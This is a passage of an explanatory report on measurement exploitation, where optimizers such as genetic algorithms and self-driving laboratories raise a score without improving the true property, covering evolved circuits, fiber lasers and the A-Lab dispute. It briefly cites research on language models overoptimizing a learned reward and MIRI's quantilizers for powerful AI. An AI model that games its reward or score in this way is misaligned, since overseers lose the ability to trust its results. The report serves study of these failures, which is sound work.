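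The property and the reading may also share a cause. Polazzo and colleagues used a robotic platform to screen 170 sets of conditions for separating virus-like particles, the empty shells of a virus, from bacterial debris. Some of these conditions used polyethylene glycol (PEG), a polymer that drives material out of solution. For a quick reading, they measured how much light the liquid still scattered. The scattering agreed best with an antibody test for intact shells when the PEG had long chains, and diverged more as the chains got shorter. Adding intact shells to the liquid barely changed the scattering, which indicates that the signal comes mostly from larger structures that leave the liquid along with the shells. An optimizer rewarded for clear liquid could therefore find conditions that remove those structures but leave the shells in the liquid. Polazzo and colleagues recommend the reading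 only as a first filter before more specific tests.

The way a laboratory calculates a score can also let a recipe score higher without working better. *Which Reaction Conditions Work on Drug-Like Molecules?* covers 66,000 reactions that chemists scored by the product's share of the total peak area, because isolating and weighing every product would have been too slow. Suppose the product's peak has an area of 30 and all the other peaks total 70, for a score of 30%. If another recipe makes half of the other material precipitate, and a filter removes it before the analysis, the score rises to 46% with no more product. The chemists included an internal standard, a fixed dose of an unrelated compound in every vial, which would reveal the loss.

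Extremal and causal failure overlap in practice. The cloudy drug solution is past a physical boundary, and its reading also rises because of something other than dissolved drug. The distinction still helps in choosing a remedy. Staying within the calibrated range helps avoid a distant region where the reading stops tracking the property, but it does little about surface roughness, which the laboratory has to hold constant or measure and correct for.

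### Telling the failures apart

Four tests help to identify why a recipe has a high reading. The table shows the usual results, though each has exceptions.

| Test | Lucky error | Artifact in a rare region | Reading raised by another route | Real improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make and measure the sample again | Gain shrinks | Gain persists | Gain persists | Gain persists |
| Measure the property by a different physical principle | Confirms only part of the gain | Does not confirm it | Does not confirm it | Confirms it |
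| Change the instrument or its settings | Gain shrinks | Gain often changes | Gain often changes | Gain usually persists |
| Search further and track the true property | Rises, but less than the reading | Rises, then drops | Often levels off | Rises with the reading |

Repeating a measurement can only show whether a result was due to luck. Independent measurement is the most informative of the four checks, and drug researchers rely on it heavily. *Target Engagement Assays in Early Drug Discovery* lists many causes of false hits, including impurities in the sample and clumps of a compound that scatter light, and describes confirming hits with several assays that work in different ways.

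A second assay helps only to the extent that it doesn't share the first one's flaw. *Inhibition of pathogenic tau signaling via blocking of the phosphatase-activating domain* reports a search for compounds that stop an antibody from binding to the protein tau. The search used pairs of beads that produce light when binding brings them together. The follow-up assays changed the antibody or used a piece of tau, but still relied on light from beads. The researchers therefore also ran a control in which a short peptide held both kinds of bead together by itself. A compound that dimmed the light in this control was interfering with the beads, whether or not it also affected tau. A self-driving laboratory could similarly run a promising recipe without an essential ingredient and check whether the reading is still high.

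Changing the measurement conditions is often easier. Diluting a clear solution by half should halve its absorbance, but a cloudy one may behave differently because its particles start to dissolve. A slower HPLC run can separate compounds that overlapped in a fast one.

Tracking the true property as the search grows is harder, because it must be measured repeatedly. This method also cannot reliably identify causal failure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models optimized against a learned score, predicts that causal failure will look like regressional failure as selection increases. Its example is answer length, which might correlate with quality only because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting for length would then produce longer answers that are no better. Manheim and Garrabrant write instead that extreme interventions can do worse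 than moderate ones. Both outcomes seem possible in a laboratory. The true property would level off if extra roughness only let out light, but would drop if the roughness short-circuited the finished cell.

A real improvement that exists in only one type of plate is a hard case for these tests. Suppose an enzyme reaction reaches 80% conversion in one brand of plastic plate and 50% in every other. The gain looks suspicious because it disappears when the plate changes. But the Assay Guidance Manual's *Microplate Selection and Recommended Practices in High-throughput Screening and Quantitative Biology* gives several reasons why a plate might affect the reaction itself, including coatings that change how much protein sticks to the walls and plastics that can leach chemicals into the well. The plate might instead affect only the reading, since even the shade of white can change an assay's performance.

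To tell whether the effect is chemical or optical, the laboratory can run the reaction in one plate and transfer the liquid to another before reading it, testing all four combinations of the two brands. If the high value depends on the reaction plate, the chemistry is different, and if it depends on the plate in the reader, the effect is optical. The Assay Guidance Manual also reports significant differences between manufacturing lots of the same plate, so even a real gain could disappear with the next order of plates. Whether the gain counts as an improvement depends on what T stands for, because it is useful to someone who will keep using that plate but not to someone who wants to run the reaction in a steel tank.

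An independent measurement can also reject a real result. In the workflow of McDonald and colleagues, the robot filters each sample before HPLC, so any product that hasn't dissolved makes the measured yield too low. A recipe that makes plenty of a poorly soluble compound could therefore show a high yield by weight but a low one by HPLC. When two measurements disagree, the laboratory still has to find out which is wrong, or whether both are.

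### Limiting the search

If the researchers in the example knew where the bad region was, they could exclude it, and the best of 10,000 films would again have a true value of 2.72. They usually don't know, so the practical alternative is to limit the search to the range where someone has compared the reading with the true property. The search then misses every good recipe outside that range.

Limiting the cause of an artifact restricts the search less than limiting the recipes. A rule that rejects wells for cloudiness, measured as signal at 320 nanometers, still lets the optimizer try any concentration that stays clear. Wakabayashi and Otsuka review versions of Bayesian optimization that can handle such constraints. However, the optimizer will then pick the highest reading among the wells that pass, and some of those may be just under the cloudiness limit.

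Using several readings helps in a similar way. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, recommend using a slate of metrics, partly because several are harder to game at once, and advise against combining them into a single score. Their advice concerns organizations and online platforms, but the problem with a single score also applies to laboratory readings. If a laboratory adds three readings together, one huge artifact can outweigh two poor results. Setting a minimum for each reading prevents this.

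**Quantilizers.** Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more general limit, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability of each option before any optimization. It ranks the options by score, keeps the top fraction f of that distribution, and draws one option at random from that fraction.

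With the random draw, no option becomes more than 1/f times as likely as it was under the base distribution. If every option has a cost of zero or more, the expected cost is therefore at most 1/f times that of drawing from the base distribution, which is 10 times for the top 10% and 100 times for the top 1%. This bound holds even if nobody knows which options are costly.

In the film example, the natural base distribution is a random choice of conditions. The artifact adds 8 in 0.1% of cases, so its average is 0.008. These are the results for a pool of films large enough that sampling variation hardly matters:

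| Fraction kept | Most that the artifact can add to the reading, on average | Highest chance of drawing a bad film | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 0.08 | 1% | 1.22 |
| Top 1% | 0.8 | 10% | 1.62 |
| Top 0.1% | 8 | 100% | −0.77 |

At 1%, the quantilizer does slightly better than the best average from taking the highest reading in this example, which was about 1.51. The last row illustrates Demski and Garrabrant's complaint that stricter selection appears to improve performance while the risk grows, possibly until a sudden failure. Tightening from 10% to 1% improves the result, but tightening by the same factor again, to 0.1%, ruins it.

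The guarantee also depends on the quality of the base distribution, which Thomas and Uminsky list as a weakness along with the loss of performance. A laboratory could reasonably use the recipes its chemists would normally try as the base distribution, but these may include few of the recipes it built the robot to find.

MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and a self-driving laboratory repeats its choice every round. A genetic algorithm that breeds from the top tenth of each generation starts each new round with an already selected population, so after three rounds the bound could be 1,000 times the base cost, not 10. A laboratory also goes back to taking the maximum if it draws 50 recipes from the top 10% and then publishes the one with the highest reading.

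In the example, a laboratory that stopped after about 100 trials would get nearly all the benefit of search and little of the harm. But the right stopping point depends on the size of the bad region. It would be about 15 trials if the region covered 1% of conditions, and several hundred if it covered 0.01%. The laboratory doesn't know how large the region is, so it can't locate the turning point in advance, a difficulty that Maier and colleagues raise. It also can't tell when to stop from the instrument's reading, because the reading keeps rising.

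**Independent measurement of winners.** The laboratory can also test the films after the search with a method based on a different physical principle, starting with the highest reading and continuing until one passes. If the second method reliably detects films from the bad region, a search of 1,000 films needs about two tests on average, and the accepted film has a true value of about 2.3 instead of 0.23. A search of 10,000 needs about ten tests and yields about 2.7. This remedy seems to offer the most improvement for the effort, even if each test requires building a complete solar cell.

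A measurement artifact wastes more experiments when the optimizer adapts to earlier results, because the laboratory may have used much of its budget around the bad region before anyone checks. Testing the leading film with the expensive measurement every few rounds limits the waste. The laboratory could also feed those results back to the optimizer, and Wakabayashi and Otsuka describe methods that combine cheap and expensive measurements. This should steer the search away from the artifact, but the expensive measurement is then no longer an independent check, because the search can select for its errors too.

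### Unusual results that are real

Bounded search also excludes real discoveries, since a breakthrough is an unusual result in an unusual part of the search space. According to MIRI's summary, quantilizers have the same limitation, because avoiding extraordinary strategies reduces the benefits as well as the risks.

Suppose that some of the rare films with readings around 7 are genuine and have a true value of 7, while the rest come from the bad region and have a true value of −1. A rule that uses only readings can't distinguish between them. A quantilizer that keeps the top 10% and has at most a 1% chance of choosing a bad film therefore also has at most a 1% chance of choosing a genuine one, if the two are equally rare. If a share r of the extreme readings is genuine, a film chosen from among them has an average true value of 8r − 1. The best ordinary film among 1,000 has a value of about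 2.29, so choosing an extreme reading is better on average only when r is above roughly 41%.

Chemists can make one independent measurement of the film in question instead of arguing at length about the value of r for their instrument. This is a good reason to let the search go almost anywhere and be strict about which results to accept. Taylor designed quantilizers for powerful AI systems, where a single bad choice might be disastrous, whereas a laboratory that makes a bad film usually loses only the film and the time it took to make. Limits on the search make more sense when a recipe could explode, or when the independent test costs more than the rest of the campaign.

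## Documented cases in evolved circuits and self-tuning lasers

Some of the clearest cases of measurement exploitation come from electronics. In the 1990s, a few researchers began using genetic algorithms to design circuits on real hardware. Software sets the switches of a configurable circuit, an instrument scores the circuit's behavior, and the algorithm breeds new designs from those that scored best. A self-driving laboratory runs the same loop on a material sample, such as a thin film, instead of a circuit.

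### An oscillator that turned out to be a radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes Layzell's attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a steady alternating signal by itself. A conventional oscillator gets its timing from a capacitor that discharges through a resistor, and low frequencies need large capacitors that are hard to fit on a chip. Layzell wanted an oscillator that ran at exactly 25 kHz without a capacitor. The genetic algorithm could connect ten transistors in any combination through a board of programmable switches.

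A converter turned the frequency of the output into a voltage that a computer could read. The computer gave each circuit 5 milliseconds to settle and then took 20 samples, 100 microseconds apart, so the measurement lasted 2 milliseconds. The score was

score = a + k · (f_min / f_max) · (f_target − |f_target − f|), if f is above 60 Hz

score = a, if f is 60 Hz or below

Here a is the average amplitude of the output, f is its average frequency, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of the 20 frequency samples, and k is a constant. The last bracket is largest when f equals the target, and the ratio f_min/f_max is largest when the frequency is steady. A steady signal at 20 kHz would get 80% of the available frequency points, and one that averaged 25 kHz but varied between 20 and 30 kHz would get two thirds.

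Layzell set the 60 Hz threshold so that a circuit could not earn frequency points by picking up hum from British mains electricity, which alternates at 50 Hz.

He added the amplitude term because the search would not start without it. A network of transistors is extremely unlikely to oscillate by chance, and preliminary experiments that rewarded only genuine oscillation confirmed this. Rewarding amplitude, even when the output was just noise, gave the algorithm something to improve from the first generation.

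Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, within 1% of the target frequency and with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their signals were only 10 to 50 millivolts and fluctuated rapidly in frequency. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers. The signals stayed steady enough to score well during the 2-millisecond measurement, which is only 50 cycles at the target frequency.

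A radio needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. The circuits used the metal tracks of the circuit board as the aerial and connected it through an open switch, which has a resistance of at least 100 megaohms. In many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage rose when someone's hand came close and stayed up until the person moved away or touched earth.

In the report's notation, T is the ability to generate a 25 kHz signal, and b(x) is the part of a circuit's score that came from a signal it received rather than generated. The converter represented the target frequency as 3 volts. If the score also counted amplitude in volts, a 50-millivolt radio scored 0.05 for amplitude and up to 3 for frequency, so nearly all of its score came from the neighboring computers' signal. The amplitude term was still essential to the failure because it selected for amplifiers,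 and adding an aerial is enough to turn an amplifier into a radio.

Giving a score of zero to any signal below 100 millivolts would have excluded these particular radios, whose signals were too weak to meet Layzell's criterion for success. It would also have removed the partial credit that got the search started.

Bird and Layzell present the radio as an achievement because the search built a sensor that nobody had designed. They know of only one earlier device like it, a 1958 electrochemical apparatus in which Gordon Pask grew metal threads that could distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one. They argue that a simulation could not have produced the radio, because programmers must specify in advance how the surroundings can affect the circuit. The same limit applies to the digital twins in *OPERA*.

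### Oscillators that needed the room

Some of Layzell's circuits did oscillate, but only by relying on other equipment. In earlier experiments, circuits had used the oscilloscope that monitored them as a path to 0 volts, and they stopped working when someone unplugged it. A simulated version worked when it included a resistor in place of the oscilloscope.

Other oscillators ran until someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, despite high-quality power supplies and extensive filtering. Such a circuit worked again when the computer reloaded it, whether the iron was on or off, but failed if the computer set the switches in a different order. It seems to have depended on some starting condition, such as a leftover charge, that only one order produced.

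Even the successful oscillators were hard to reproduce. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones shifted the frequency by as much as 30%, and a simulation that included all the stray capacitance Layzell expected in the circuit did not oscillate.

### Thompson's tone discriminator

Thompson (1996), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, set a genetic algorithm the task of designing a circuit that would output a steady 5 volts for one of two tones, 1 kHz and 10 kHz, and 0 volts for the other. The hardware was a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose logic cells software can rewire, and the algorithm could use a 10-by-10 corner of it. The circuit had no clock or outside components to time the tones, and each cell responds in a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the tones alternate. Many people thought the task was impossible.

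Each test played ten half-second tones in random order and took about five seconds. With a population of 50 and 5,000 generations, that comes to roughly 250,000 tests, and the experiment ran for two to three weeks. An integrator added up the output voltage during each tone, giving a reading i. The score was

score = (1/10) · |k₁ · (sum of i over the 1 kHz tones) − k₂ · (sum of i over the 10 kHz tones)|

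The experiment depended on the precise values of the constants k₁ = 1/30,730.746 and k₂ = 1/30,527.973. A square wave is high half the time at any frequency, so a circuit that passes its input to its output should give the same average voltage for both tones. But the constants imply that the integrator read about 0.7% higher at 1 kHz. Thompson chose them by experiment so that a pass-through circuit would score zero.

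With equal constants, a circuit that acted only as a piece of wire would have scored about 0.3% of the maximum. This small score mattered because no circuit in the first random population showed any ability at the task. Thompson reports that it made these useless circuits "an inescapable local optimum", meaning that the search settled on them and small changes could not lead to anything better. He removed this measurement artifact by calibrating the instrument on a circuit he knew to be worthless.

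Calibrating the score on one worthless circuit may favor another. A circuit that outputs a constant 5 volts should produce the same integrator reading for every tone, but the unequal constants would still give it about 0.7% of the maximum score. The best circuit in the first generation output a constant 5 volts, although Thompson attributes its score to noise. The search didn't get stuck on that circuit. After 220 generations, the best circuit mostly copied its input to its output, with a fast ripple on top. The output looked right by generation 3,500, and the last stray spikes disappeared at around generation 4,100.

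Thompson then fixed the output of one cell after another at a constant value to see which cells mattered. The working circuit used only 32 of the 100 cells. Some cells had no connecting path to the output, yet fixing their outputs made the circuit worse, in one case severely. He suggests that these cells affected their neighbors through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

The circuit had evolved at a chip temperature of about 31°C (±5°C) and worked perfectly across that range. Its output began to flicker when the chip was warmed to 43°C with a light bulb or cooled to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows. Moving the design to another corner of the same chip cut the best circuit's score by about 7%. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score in the new position, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

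### Strange methods and false scores

People often discuss the radio and the tone discriminator together, but only the radio is a case of measurement exploitation. Thompson's tone discriminator exploited the physics of the chip, as he had hoped it would. Its method was odd, but its score was accurate because the circuit did distinguish the tones. This was visible on an oscilloscope that played no part in the score.

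The tone discriminator might still have been unsuitable as a commercial design. If T is the ability to work on any chip at any temperature, the score overstated T, because every test used the same corner of one chip at nearly the same temperature. Thompson proposed testing each design on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, and basing its score on all the results. This is sensible, though he admits that no set of tests can cover every combination of chip and operating conditions.

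The soldering-iron circuits also belong with Thompson's, because they oscillated while the computer scored them and failed when conditions changed. The circuits that depended on the oscilloscope are harder to classify. They too oscillated during the test, but the oscilloscope meant to observe them was supplying a missing part of the circuit. If the goal is a circuit that oscillates on its own, that contribution is an artifact. Disconnecting the oscilloscope revealed the problem, whereas checking the output on it again would only have confirmed the result.

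An independent measurement revealed the radio, but the limits of Thompson's circuit appear only when someone repeats the test on different hardware or in different surroundings.

### Lasers that settled on noisy pulses

The best-documented optical case involves mode-locked fiber lasers. Such a laser sends light around a loop of glass fiber and emits regular pulses, often shorter than a trillionth of a second. It emits these pulses only when the light's polarization is right, and suitable settings are rare. Winters, Kirchner and colleagues (2017), in *Electronic initiation and optimization of nonlinear polarization evolution mode-locking*, tried 1,000,000 random settings in 17 hours and found about 22,000 that mode-locked. Several groups have therefore used genetic algorithms to tune these lasers.

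One of the first scores was the strength of the second harmonic, the light of doubled frequency that some crystals produce when intense light passes through them. This signal grows with the square of the intensity, so it rises when the same energy is squeezed into a shorter pulse, which makes it a reasonable sign of short pulses. But *Towards 'smart lasers'* (Woodward and Kelleher, 2016) reports that a group that optimized a single score of this kind could not obtain clean single pulses repeatably, and that its laser tended toward noise-like pulses.

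A noise-like pulse is a packet of disorganized light whose internal structure changes completely from one pulse to the next. Girardot (2022) explains in a doctoral thesis that these packets carry a lot of energy and have a very broad spectrum, both of which can look like success. The second-harmonic signal cannot rule them out. For example, a clean pulse might last 1 picosecond, while a burst spreads the same energy over ten spikes of 0.1 picoseconds each. Both have the same intensity and the same total time with the light on, so they produce equal second-harmonic signals. If each spike lasted only 0.05 picoseconds, the burst's signal would be twice as strong as the clean pulse's.

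Woodward and Kelleher described another group's results to motivate their own method, so they had a reason to stress the failure. But they also ran their own laser with a single score of the same kind and saw similar unstable behavior, with several pulses in the loop at once. The other group's follow-up, *Toward an autosetting mode-locked fiber laser cavity* (Andral, Buguet and colleagues, 2016), reports that the laser produced distinct kinds of pulses after the team designed suitable scores.

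Woodward and Kelleher's repair was to add up scores from three instruments with equal weights. They mapped each score across a range of settings to find what it could and couldn't separate:

| Instrument | What raises the score | What it helps to identify | Weakness when used alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical spectrum analyzer | A broad range of wavelengths | Whether the laser is on, and whether it is mode-locked or merely emitting slow bursts | Stable single pulses, multiple pulses and unstable pulses all look broad |
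| Electrical spectrum analyzer | A strong signal at the loop's own frequency, with even harmonics | Mode-locked states | Does not reliably pick out stable single pulses |
| Oscilloscope | One tall pulse per trip around the loop | Single rather than multiple pulses | A poor guide early in the search |

All ten runs started with the laser off and reached stable single pulses. A typical run tried 30 settings per generation for about 20 generations and took less than half an hour. The team then checked the pulses with an autocorrelator, which compares a pulse with a delayed copy of itself and was not part of the score. It confirmed that the pulses were coherent and shorter than a picosecond, but also showed that their length varied by about 0.15 picoseconds between runs. None of the three scored instruments was fast enough to measure pulse length directly, so the search could not improve it further.

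Adding scores can let one huge artifact dominate the total, but it seems to have worked here because the instruments were weak at different points and no bad state scored extremely well on any of them. Ten runs on one laser are decent evidence about that laser but little evidence about others.

### Checking a laser's score before and during the search

A laser can change state within moments, so a single reading may catch it in a good state. Winters and colleagues measured the signal several times in a row to reject lasers that emit slow bursts. Repeated measurements can expose an intermittent artifact but not a constant one. Longer or repeated sampling might also have caught the evolved radio, whose frequency fluctuated outside the 2-millisecond window.

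The laser's previous state also matters. A mode-locked laser can stay mode-locked at settings from which it would never start, so a setting may score well only because of the one before it. Woodward and Kelleher compared scans with and without a reset between settings and found a visible but small effect. They skipped the reset during the search to save time. Because the order of tests kept changing, they expected the algorithm to eliminate settings that scored well only once. Thompson was more careful and reset the chip before every test. But a reset does not fully solve the problem, since Layzell's circuits depended on the order in which the computer set the switches.

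The simplest safeguard is to compare the score with the laser's actual state before trusting the optimizer. *Real-time programmable mode-locked fiber laser with a human-like algorithm* (2018) reports a scan in which the region of high scores overlapped with the region where the laser was mode-locked. The score levelled off at the top because the pulses there exceeded the range of the recording electronics. An optimizer could still have used the score to find a mode-locked state, but not to pick the best one.

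A scan like this works well with only a few controls. Winters and colleagues estimate that their four controls allow about 150 billion combinations at fine resolution, so even a million tests would cover less than 0.001% of them.

### Unstable breathers

A later pair of laser papers shows a score becoming inadequate as the goal changed. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent breathing soliton generation in ultrafast fibre lasers*, wanted "breathers", pulses that swell and shrink in a regular cycle as they travel around the loop. The cycle creates extra peaks, called sidebands, on either side of the laser's main frequency in the electrical spectrum. The natural score is therefore the share of the signal that lies outside the central peak:

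C = (total signal − signal in the central peak) / total signal

Rewarding sidebands alone would not be enough, because noise-like pulses and a kind of slow fluctuation in a laser that isn't mode-locked can also produce them. Wu and colleagues therefore added a reward for strong pulses, restarted the search if a pulse was suspiciously intense, and checked that there was only one pulse per round trip. A setting had to meet these minimum requirements before its sidebands counted. The search then found a breather within two generations, or about six minutes.

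The group's next paper, *Farey tree and devil's staircase of frequency-locked breathers in ultrafast lasers* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), is about breathers whose cycle locks to a simple fraction of the laser's own frequency. It reports that the old score could not distinguish locked breathers from unlocked ones and usually led the algorithm to unlocked, unstable ones. The group replaced it with a score based on how far the breathing frequency stands out above the noise. The algorithm then found locked states in eight generations in one example, and in many repeats a high signal-to-noise ratio always went with locking. Measured with a separate frequency counter, the breathing frequency of a locked state varied with a standard deviation of about 2 Hz, compared with about 7,200 Hz for an unlocked one.

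This is a weaker case of exploitation than the noise-like pulses, because the search using the 2021 score did find breathers, as intended. According to Wu and colleagues, it ended in unstable states because they occupy a wider range of settings. If a score rates good and bad states equally, the search will usually return whichever is more common, so it can return a false optimum that scores no higher than the true one.

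### Shaped pulses and mixed signals

In femtosecond pulse shaping, a genetic algorithm reshapes a very short laser pulse to steer a chemical or physical process, and the pulse's score is often a ratio or difference of signals. In three experiments from this field, effects other than the intended one could raise the score, but none of the experiments ended in a clear false optimum.

Carroll, Pearson and colleagues (2006), in *Spectral phase effects on nonlinear resonant photochemistry of 1,3-cyclohexadiene in solution*, come closest to a case of measurement exploitation by a self-tuning laser. They wanted laser pulses that would open a ring-shaped molecule to form hexatriene, and they scored each pulse by how much ultraviolet light the sample then absorbed between 260 and 280 nanometers. Intense pulses also broke up the solvent, and the fragments absorbed in the same range. Compared with the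 shortest pulse the laser could make, the highest-scoring pulse roughly doubled the hexatriene signal and raised the solvent background by about 13%, so most of the gain came from hexatriene. In other runs the background rose more.

For a second score, the team subtracted the absorption between 280 and 300 nanometers, where hexatriene contributes little. In one set of experiments, this halved the background but left the hexatriene signal almost the same as with the shortest pulse, so the doubling was lost. In another set, the second score cut the background by a third relative to the first score, but the hexatriene signal fell correspondingly.

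Waiting longer before measuring diagnosed the problem better. At 1 nanosecond after the pulse, the score rose somewhat with the pulse's calculated power, but at 12 nanoseconds that relationship disappeared. Hexatriene is stable over this period and the solvent fragments are not, so Carroll and colleagues concluded that the solvent had caused the relationship. They also tested the solvent alone and found that hexane produced no hexatriene. Separate spectra of fresh samples treated with the winning pulses confirmed that those pulses made more hexatriene.

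*Coherent control using adaptive learning algorithms* (Pearson, White and colleagues) describes an experiment in which laser pulses ionized pairs of sodium atoms. The algorithm was scored on the share of pairs that broke apart for one goal and the share that stayed together for the other, reaching 73% and 88% respectively. The winning pulses looked much like ordinary short, intense pulses and long, weak ones. They gave little evidence of a subtle quantum mechanism, but the measurement was accurate and the ions really did change. In a separate experiment on methanol, light from an unrelated effect overlapped with the signal of interest. Pearson and colleagues subtracted this light in the score from the outset, so it had little chance to mislead the search.

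In *Feedback Quantum Control of Population Transfer*, Bardeen, Yakovlev and colleagues optimized laser pulses on the same dye using two different scores. When they scored fluorescence per unit of laser power, the best pulse was narrow in wavelength and tuned toward the dye's absorption peak. When they scored fluorescence alone, the best pulse used full power and the full spectrum, with low frequencies arriving before high ones. Each pulse was a correct result for its score, so although a ratio can be a bad score, a surprising optimum alone does not show that it is.

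### How the cases came to light

In the radio and the noise-like laser, the score rewarded a sign of success that something else could also produce. A score that helps a search get started has to reward designs that don't work yet, so it can also reward designs that will never work. Layzell needed this kind of partial credit to start his search. Thompson had a similar need, since his earlier experiments failed when the score recorded only whether the output was above or below a threshold. Tuning a laser requires a measurement quick enough to repeat hundreds of times.

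Foresight helped only with artifacts that were already known. Layzell blocked mains hum but did not anticipate signals from nearby computers, whereas Wu and colleagues could screen for bad laser states because those states were well known. Laboratories exploring new materials should worry about this more than groups tuning familiar lasers, because nobody has a complete list of what can go wrong with a new material.

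The optimizers in these cases were simple genetic algorithms with populations of a few dozen. This is evidence that exploitation doesn't require intelligence. The cases don't show whether intelligence makes a difference, because none of them compared weak and strong optimizers on the same flawed instrument.

The record is also a biased sample. Someone found the evolved radio by checking Layzell's circuits with an oscilloscope after the search. If the laboratory had trusted the score, it would have counted the radios as oscillators. Electrical engineers and laser physicists can make such a check in minutes, so their mistakes surface more easily than mistakes about a property that takes weeks to measure. The evolved radio also makes a better story than a solvent background of 13%, so people will retell it for longer.

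Other failures go unreported because researchers fix them before publishing. Thompson's wire-like circuits appear only in two sentences about calibration constants. The noise-like pulses and unstable breathers were reported largely because a later group needed to explain why its score was better. A group that fixed the same problem in an afternoon would have had little reason to mention it.

It is therefore impossible to calculate a rate of exploitation from these cases. Suppose the literature contains three clear examples. If one exploited campaign in ten gets an independent check, and one in ten of the exploits found this way is published, the three examples represent about 300 exploited campaigns. If half get a check and every exploit found is published, they represent six. The number of campaigns without exploitation is just as uncertain. Bird and Layzell come closest to a usable count,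 with ten successes in 20 runs, but they do not say how many of the other ten produced radios.

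## Autonomous chemistry and biology laboratories: what their measurements did and did not show

Someone with an oscilloscope could expose the evolved radio within minutes. It is much harder to establish what robots have made in self-driving chemistry and biology laboratories, which work with powders and cell extracts. Two of these laboratories have published enough detail for outsiders to judge their measurements. A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic powders, and its first results led to a dispute that lasted more than two years. The other, at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, connected its robots to OpenAI's language model GPT-5 to try to make a protein more cheaply.

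### How A-Lab judged its own products

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes 17 days in which A-Lab ran 353 experiments and tried to make 57 compounds. By the current count, it made 36. The targets came from the Materials Project, a database of calculated crystal structures. The team chose compounds that the calculations predicted to be stable or nearly so and that had no entry in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), which lists structures known from experiments.

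For each target, a machine-learning model proposed up to five combinations of starting powders by analogy with published syntheses, and a second model proposed a temperature. Robots mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground the product and measured it by X-ray diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays strongly at angles that depend on the spacing of its atoms, which gives a characteristic pattern of peaks. The software worked backward from this pattern to the contents of the powder:

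1. A neural network named the compounds in the powder. It had learned from simulated patterns of the target and of known compounds with the same elements, 200 for each, including the kinds of distortion that real samples show.
2. The software repeated this analysis 100 times, each time with a random half of the network's connections switched off, and kept the answer that came up most often.
3. A second program checked the answer by Rietveld refinement. This method calculates the pattern that a proposed mixture should give, then adjusts quantities such as the atomic spacing and the amount of each compound until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible.
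4. The refinement gave each compound's share of the weight. If the target made up more than half of the powder, A-Lab stopped working on it. Otherwise an active-learning algorithm, which uses earlier results to choose the next experiment, proposed new recipes.

People took over the analysis when the automated fit was poor. The paper originally reported 41 successes among 58 targets and called the products "novel materials" in its title.

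### The reanalysis and the correction

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, went through those 41 products and two more that the A-Lab team had obtained by regrinding and reheating samples by hand. In 36 of the 43, the target supposedly made up more than half of the powder. Leeman and colleagues found at least one of four problems in 35 of these 36:

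| Problem | Cases out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the measured one very poorly, often missing strong peaks | 18 |
| The refinement used a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| The prediction is an ordered version of a known disordered compound, and nothing shows that the product was ordered | 24 |
| The compound is correctly identified but was already in the ICSD | 3 |

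They concluded that A-Lab had made no new materials.

Disorder was the most common problem, and Mg₃NiO₄, one of the two products made with human help, shows how it arises. Magnesium and nickel each have their own positions in the predicted crystal, but in ordinary mixtures of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide they share the same positions at random. The ordered crystal would produce extra peaks, including one near 21 degrees, but the measured pattern lacks them. The atomic spacing is about a quarter of the way from that of magnesium oxide to that of nickel oxide, which matches the proportions in the recipe. The powder therefore had the right composition but belonged to a family of materials chemists had studied for years.

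In other cases, diffraction could not have settled the question. One target contained lead, tin, antimony and oxygen. Tin and antimony scatter X-rays almost equally, so the compound's diffraction pattern is nearly identical whether those atoms are ordered or disordered. Leeman and colleagues could explain the data with the known disordered compound plus some tin oxide.

Robert Palgrave, one of the critics, told Chemistry World (2024) that the automated refinement was at the level of a complete novice. In a December 2023 reply quoted by the magazine, A-Lab's leader Gerbrand Ceder agreed that "a human can perform a higher-quality refinement on these samples". He added that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, not what the best human could. According to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, he also supplied new evidence that the compounds contained the right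 ingredients. That evidence doesn't show whether the compounds were ordered or disordered, since both versions have the same ingredients.

In January 2026, *Nature* published an *Author Correction* in which Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explained that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They also removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, which left 40 reported successes among 57 targets. They then refined the diffraction patterns again by hand, confirming 36 of the 40 and classing four as inconclusive because known compounds could also explain those patterns. Reviewers for the journal assessed this reanalysis. The critics' 36 is a different set, which left out products containing less than half of the target.

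In the correction, the A-Lab team largely concedes the critics' point about novelty. The dispute over identification depends partly on the definition of success, because the corrected paper counts a partly disordered version of the target as a success. A-Lab succeeded 36 times if T is a powder containing a material with the target's composition and basic structure, but Leeman and colleagues would put the number at zero if T is a compound that nobody had made before. The two sides may still disagree about some of the poor fits. Leeman and colleagues had to digitize published images of the patterns and do not regard their own fits as definitive.

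### Whether A-Lab's search exploited the diffractometer

Most of A-Lab's errors were not measurement exploitation, because A-Lab rarely used diffraction results to choose recipes. It made 30 of the 36 confirmed compounds with recipes from the literature model, which used no diffraction results for those targets. Active learning improved the yield for nine targets, six of which had started at zero. In those nine cases, the search could in principle have favored products that the software misidentified, but the algorithm relies on calculated reaction energies as well as diffraction results.

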